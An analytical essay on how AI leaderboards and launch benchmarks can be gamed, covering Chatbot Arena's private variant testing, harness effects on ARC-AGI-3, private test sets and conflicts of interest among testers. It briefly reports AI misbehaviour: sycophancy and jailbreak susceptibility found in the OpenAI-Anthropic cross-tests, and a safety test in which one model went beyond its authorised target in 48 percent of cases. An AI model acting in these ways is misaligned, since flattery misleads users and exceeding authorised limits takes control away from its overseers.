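Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena retired old models. They report that Arena "silently" retired 205 of the 243 models, by showing them in ten battles or fewer over about seven weeks, while its official list named 47. But the paper's percentages for each type of licence add up to 205 only if the total includes about 38 models that Arena had officially listed, which leaves about 167 retired without notice. These made up roughly 87 percent of the open models and half of the proprietary ones, so the complaint that Arena treated them unequally still holds.

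Retiring a model can distort the ratings of the models that stay. In a simulation with four models, most of the early battles were on one kind of task and most of the later ones were on another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order because that model missed most of the battles on the second kind of task. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Arena.

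### Arena's reply

In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena did not address the point that interested him most, that a company could submit dozens of models and publish only the best. He was right to object, because best-of-N selection depends on hiding the scores of unreleased models.

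LMArena later answered the paper's claims one by one.

**The size of the gain.** Arena objected that the simulated gain of 100 points came from a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a leaderboard's job. Arena's argument is stronger, because its 11 points are close to the 14 in the table of equally good variants above, and the formula in the paper's appendix gives about 18. But Arena now requires only 1,000 votes, and at that number its estimate would rise to about 19 points, which is often more than the gap between close rivals.

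Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received different scores, but Arena correctly pointed out that their margins of error overlapped. The paper was wrong to treat the difference as a surprise. The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, though, because a company allowed to choose between two scores will choose the higher one either way.

Arena replied to the charge of favouritism that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, within the limits of Arena's capacity. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That is a fair defence against the charge that Arena turned companies away. However, Cohere began submitting private variants only after it found out that others were doing so, and permission is of little use to developers who don't know about it. The figure for Cohere also has no bearing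 on Meta's 27 variants.

Answering the charge that its policy was secret, Arena noted that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the published rules lacked the part that mattered most here. Arena also claimed that it had only ever published results for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its listing of the experimental Maverick.

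Arena said open models made up 40.9 percent of its data, compared with the 8.8 percent it attributed to the paper. Most of this dispute was about the definition of "open". The lower figure covers only models under fully open-source licences, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's own total to 38.6 percent. Arena was right that readers could mistake the lower figure for the share of all open models.

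**Training on Arena data.** Arena denied that the experiment showed a 112 percent gain on the live site, because the gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge. The objection is valid, but Arena's researchers created ArenaHard to predict the site's rankings and reported a 98.6 percent correlation with them. They therefore can't easily dismiss the test as irrelevant when others use it for the same purpose.

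Arena didn't dispute that it showed some models more often than others. It said it showed the best ones more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies had many of these. This policy is reasonable for a free service, but it gives the leading companies more data that they can use to stay ahead.

In a broader defence quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing helps companies suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This depends on how well voters' preferences match what users need. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had become suspicious of the site after a Gemini model ranked first by a wide margin but disappointed him when he used it. He also noticed small models that ranked near the top but knew little about the world.

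### What Arena had changed by late 2026

The paper made five recommendations. Arena's policy in late October 2026 had adopted one of them fully.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late October 2026 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Developers may withdraw an unreleased model, and its results stay private | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit | No |
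| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena gives examples of reasons for retirement but doesn't balance the groups | No |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments | Partly |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles | Yes |

Arena's policy included the equal chances by the time of its April 2026 revision. Arena had also improved how it reweights votes in July 2025, which makes the ratings fairer but doesn't give a rarely shown model any more data.

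Arena's own main remedy was to mark scores as "preliminary". In its reply to the paper, it planned to do this only if the company had tested more than ten models at once, and to keep the mark until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it introduced on 18 September 2025 is better because it covers every model that went through anonymous testing. But the rule requires only "enough" fresh votes, so readers don't know when Arena will remove the mark. They also can't tell whether the company tested one variant or 27.

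Arena can go further and leave out early votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards. It used only votes cast since 1 July, three weeks after it first listed the model. Arena gave no reason in its changelog and did not connect the change with private testing there. Doing the same for every model previously tested under a code name would completely remove the luck of best-of-N selection from their scores.

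Arena requires written confirmation on the open route, which offers some protection against a repeat of the Maverick case. Its policy does not require this for anonymous tests, although votes from those tests can count towards a released model's preliminary score.

Two of the three recommendations that Arena has not adopted, publishing every score and limiting private variants, have drawbacks. If every test score became permanently public, companies would have a reason to submit only versions they expected to do well. They would then learn less about the weaknesses of early versions while there was still time to fix them. A limit of three variants at a time would reduce the average excess from 22 points to 9 in the example above, but a company could test three, withdraw them and submit three more. A limit on the total number of variants for each release would be harder to evade.

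### What an honest report should state

Willison asked for a footnote beside any model in first place, giving the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of those it didn't release. A company can publish this itself without waiting for Arena to require it. A full report would include:

- **The model.** The exact version that voters saw, with its system prompt and settings, and whether customers get the same one.
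- **The number of variants.** Every version that the company tested for this release, including those it withdrew, with the dates and the leaderboards.
- **The other scores.** At least the lowest and highest ratings, with the number of votes behind each. The variants can stay nameless, so this reveals little about future products.
- **The method of choice.** Whether the company took the highest rating or also considered other tests, and whether it settled this before seeing the results.
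- **A fresh score.** A rating based only on votes cast after the choice, with its margin of error.
- **Use of the data.** Whether the company trained the model on prompts or votes from the site.

For example, the developer of the invented model Tern might write: "We tested nine variants in March, with 1,000 votes each. Their ratings ran from 1,391 to 1,428, and we released the highest. It has since received 4,000 new votes and a rating of 1,414, plus or minus 11." Readers can then see that the chosen variant's rating fell 14 points after it was selected. Nine equally good variants would typically span about 33 points by chance, and these spanned 37, so they were probably similar in quality.

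A company that has collected 27,000 votes on 27 variants can publish a rating without the 22 points due to luck by collecting 1,000 new votes on the winner and scoring it on those alone. This increases the number of votes by less than 4 percent.

A company that publishes a fresh score still has to give the number of variants it tested, because readers can't tell from the score how long it searched for a version that suits the site's voters. If it first used a program such as AutoEval to predict the votes on 200 variants and then sent the best five to live testing, it should report both numbers. Arena gives each anonymous model its own label, so it could confirm how many variants reached the site, but only the company knows how many it discarded before that.

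## Comparing with rivals on fixed tests

When models are tested on a fixed set of tasks, their scores don't depend on who visits a voting site or what they ask. But the tester still decides how to run each model, and those decisions can change a score by tens of points. Readers need to know how the models were run before comparing two developers' scores.

### What has to be equal

The models must receive the same tasks in the same form. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, has models answer questions about long professional documents. Surge AI sends each document to the model developer's own document reader. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds page images for models that can use them, because a developer's document reader is part of its product, not of the model. Both testers use the same 100 tasks, but they use different AI models as graders, and Artificial Analysis warns that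 their scores aren't directly comparable.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 46, which is 12 points below Opus at its highest setting and 11 points above it at its lowest.

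Higher effort settings also cost more. Opus costs $0.98 per task at the low setting and $10.04 at the highest. Among the ten top-scoring models, the cost per task ranges from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The number of attempts must match as well. Suppose a model solves a task on half of its tries. A tester who averages the tries gives it 50 percent, one who counts the best of three gives it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent, and one who requires five successes out of five gives it 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Artificial Analysis averages the tries on most of its tests but requires five successes out of five on a test of data analysis.

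Finally, the tested version should be the one customers get. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as running at maximum effort "with Opus 4.8 as fallback model". Some answers may have come from the older model, so the score applies to that setup.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The harness caused the largest differences of all in the tests described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the aim and plan its moves. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, so a model can finish a game and still lose points for taking unnecessary actions.

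OpenAI had objected to the test in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to two features of the standard harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had a record of its moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

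OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced roughly a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its own products do. It also acknowledged ARC Prize's reasoning that a bare harness makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer.

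When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games using two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
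| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Standard harness, Astra generally did better the more it reasoned, although it did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the adapter added 61 points with reasoning switched off, even though there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles the earlier conversation.

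Astra's 62.7 percent can be compared with Sol's 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5's 30.16 percent because all three models used the same simple software. Its 99.9 percent shows how well it plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. The second score is more useful to programmers who plan to build on OpenAI's API, since they can use those features.

Neither number shows which company's complete system plays best, because that would require running every rival in its own best harness. The Strands Agents team, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent in its harness. Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Unless ARC Prize ran these harnesses on its unpublished games, the results come from public ones, which a developer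 can study in advance. The public games also seem easier, since Sol scored 13.3 percent on them and 7.8 percent on the unpublished ones. Even so, Astra's 33-point lead over Opus 5 in the Standard harness may vanish when both run in good harnesses, because both would score close to the maximum and the test could no longer distinguish them.

Many people instead saw Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web admits that it published this comparison too. The gap is 92 points, but it falls to 55 when both models use the Standard harness. OpenAI's July experiment suggests that Sol would also have scored much higher with the adapter.

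Comparisons with people need similar care. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, but the score also measures efficiency, so solving every game does not guarantee 100 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. ARC Prize's own baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels. Since the baseline leaves out people who failed, beating it is a little harder than beating the typical participant.

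OpenAI presented the result as a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, declined to make that claim. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses and labels each score with the harness that produced it.

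### Published questions and private ones

Anyone can check a published question for mistakes and run it on another model. A developer can also train on it, either on purpose or because it appears in text collected from the internet.

A model can win by training on only part of a suite. Gordienko and colleagues also studied 22 models on a suite of 57 subjects. To reach first place, a typical model needed training on 16 subjects when the leaderboard used a plain average, and on 44.5 when it used the average share of rivals beaten. The calculation assumes that training on a subject makes a model the best at it, so real cheating would probably take more work.

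A private test set makes this much harder, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are clear and the answers correct. The questions also don't stay completely secret, because to test a model that only its developer can run, the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize calls its unpublished games "Semi-Private". Hiding the answers gives some protection, because a developer that records a question still has to work out the solution.

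Artificial Analysis (2026) began shifting its index towards private tests in September "to prevent gaming" and released version 5 on 28 October. News reports put the private share at 60 percent, which matches the total of the weights Artificial Analysis publishes for the private tests.

| Test in Index v5 | Kind of work | Weight | Questions or answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
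| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and guessing | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Jobs across business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | No |
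| GDP.pdf | Long documents | 5% | No |

The 60 percent is a share of the score. About three-quarters of the questions are private, because AA-Omniscience alone has 3,000 of the roughly 5,200. The weight given to the same kinds of test was already rising before version 5, from 40 percent in version 4.2 to 45 percent in version 4.3, when Artificial Analysis added AutomationBench-AA.

A developer can still raise its version 5 score by training on the public tests. If doing so added 20 points to its score on every public test, its index score would rise by 8 points, compared with 11 under version 4.3.

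### Why open-weight models fell behind on version 5

On version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, the gap was 12 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That gap counts Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot had promised to release its weights by 4 November and had not yet done so. The best models with published weights scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Claude.

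IT之家 attributes the change to private questions, which it argues removed the advantage of models optimised for public ones. This is possible, but two of Kimi's widest gaps were on public tests. It scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond against 68 for Opus, and 34 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10 percent, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus. It is also a cleaned and updated selection from an older public test, so a developer that had trained on the old questions would have expected to do well on it.

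Version 5 may also have spread scores further apart. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the spread of Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores across effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled to 20. Each spread is within a single model, so one company's training can't explain the growth in the way it could explain a gap between companies. Training on old questions could contribute, since a memorised answer needs little reasoning, but harder tasks are a simpler explanation. Doubling the old gap of 3 points would give 6, so this effect probably explains only part of the change.

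Removing easy questions can widen the gaps between models' scores. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 CritPt problems because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. Suppose one model solves 50 of the 70 problems and another solves 42, and both solve all 30 of the dropped problems. Their scores are 71 and 60 percent, a gap of 11 points. On the remaining 40 problems, they solve 20 and 12, so their scores become 50 and 30 percent. The gap grows to 20 points, although neither model has changed.

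Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of work by removing its test of long-context reasoning and an older test of scientific programming, and giving 15 percent of the weight to FrontierCode 2.0. This test measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. A developer may have put less work into producing changes that maintainers would accept than into producing code that runs.

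Testers could better detect training on old questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. To check that the difficulty matches, they could give both sets to people, or to models released before the old questions were. A model that had trained on the old set should then show a larger drop in score on the new one than other models do. Without that comparison, the gap on version 5 is good evidence that open-weight models do worse on its tasks, but weak evidence that their developers trained on the earlier ones.

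### Mistakes in the questions

Outsiders can find faults in a published test. For example, SWE-bench Pro tests how well models repair and extend real software. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in an audit that about 30 percent of its public tasks were broken.

The effect on scores depends on how the tasks are broken. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70 percent. A model that scored 80 percent would have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because it had seen the answers that the faulty checks expected. If the checks were too lenient, bad solutions would pass and every score would be too high. In both cases, the faults could cause a gap of a few points between two models.

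OpenAI sells models that compete on this test, so it has an interest in discrediting tasks its models do badly on. But the tasks are public, so a rival can examine them and disagree, which no outsider could do with a private set.

Private tests also have faults. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. In November 2026 it regraded every model on CritPt after the test's creators had improved the grading. To its credit, it announced both changes, but outsiders can't tell how many mistakes remain. It also publishes sample questions for some of its private tests, so readers can see what kind of work they involve. A tester could go further by letting independent experts inspect the full set under an agreement, and by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

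The grader can also introduce errors. On AA-Briefcase, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the work, which is meant to limit any bias towards one company's style. Each check has a single judge that grades every model on it, though that judge may still give higher marks to answers like its own.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both published their findings that August.

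OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the developer's standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but were easier to talk out of their safety rules than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

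The result on factual questions shows why a table should not report false statements alone, since a model that declined every question would make none. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by scoring AA-Omniscience in two parts, with 10 index points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. A model that declined every question would earn only the 5 points for not guessing.

A rival has the skill to design hard tests and little reason to be lenient. It may also write tests that suit its own models, which it knows far better. The two companies tested each other's models through an API, so neither could examine the other's training data or the internals of its models. OpenAI cautioned that differences in access and in familiarity with the models made an exact comparison difficult. The exercise could find faults that internal testing had missed, but too late to stop a launch, because the models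 were already on sale.

### Who pays the examiner

Independent testing is expensive. The 12 runs of Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 table cost about $359,000 in total. The companies with the most reason to pay for such testing are often the ones being tested.

Arena's paid service gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. By June 2026 it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate in December (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income isn't recurring and depends on how much customers use the service. This worsens the conflict of interest, because a large customer that dislikes its ranking could quickly cut its spending.

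Even if Arena never alters a vote, a company that pays it for a detailed analysis of its model's losses can fix the causes sooner than one that sees only its public rating. This adds to the advantage large developers already had in access to data. Arena's main safeguards are that the developer of a public model can't suppress a bad score, and that Arena releases votes and code, which let outsiders repeat part of the calculation. It could strengthen these safeguards by marking its customers on the leaderboard.

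Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its full reports, so it has to please readers as well as developers. It also relies on developers for early access. It helped Anthropic by testing Claude Fable 5 before launch, and could publish the result on launch day. A testing firm that angered a developer might have to wait until everyone else could test the model. Artificial Analysis's defence is that it publishes its prompts, weights and methods, but readers can't use these to repeat the private tests.

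Even when a nonprofit such as ARC Prize runs the test, the developer can choose what to quote. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested". ARC Prize agrees on its own page that the progress is large, but it also gives the 62.7 percent and explains why it isn't claiming AGI.

Ownership can create the same problem, as with Stripe's agreed purchase of OpenRouter. A gateway's owner benefits from more traffic, so it has a reason to promote whatever model is attracting attention. Patrick Collison's praise for Ox Alpha is a small example. OpenRouter publishes traffic rankings and decides which previews to host, so its answer that it only passed on requests is incomplete. After the sale, it would help if OpenRouter stated whether Stripe has any say in the rankings or the choice of previews.

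### Reading a launch table

A launch table can also change after publication. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8 percent to 78 percent and then to 83 percent. Two other Anthropic scores rose, so not every change helped OpenAI.

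Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, has a less suspicious explanation for revised scores. He says the model version, harness and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure, so that readers can tell a correction from a search for a better score.

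A reader can check most launch tables in a few minutes:

1. **Find out who ran each test.** OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases on a new safety test, against 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote the test and compared Astra with its own earlier model.
2. **Compare the harness for every model in the row.** If the new model has better memory or tools than its rivals, look for a score from a common harness.
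3. **Look up the effort setting and whether customers can buy it.** OpenAI raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that it doesn't sell.
4. **Check the attempts and the cost.** An average over three tries and the best of three are different measurements, and a small lead may cost ten times as much.
5. **Match the version to the product.** The model's name, date, safeguards and any fallback model should be the same as for the version on sale.
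6. **Count the tasks.** Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, so a score of 67 percent has a margin of error of up to 11 points either way. A rate of 0 percent means little without the number of cases.
7. **See whether the questions are public.** If they are, look for an audit and consider whether the model may have trained on them. If they are private, find out who has checked them.
8. **Look for tests that the developer left out.** Around the time of the launch, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on the index then in use, level with the model it replaced and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.
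9. **Save a copy with the date.** If a figure changes later, the old page will show what the developer first claimed.
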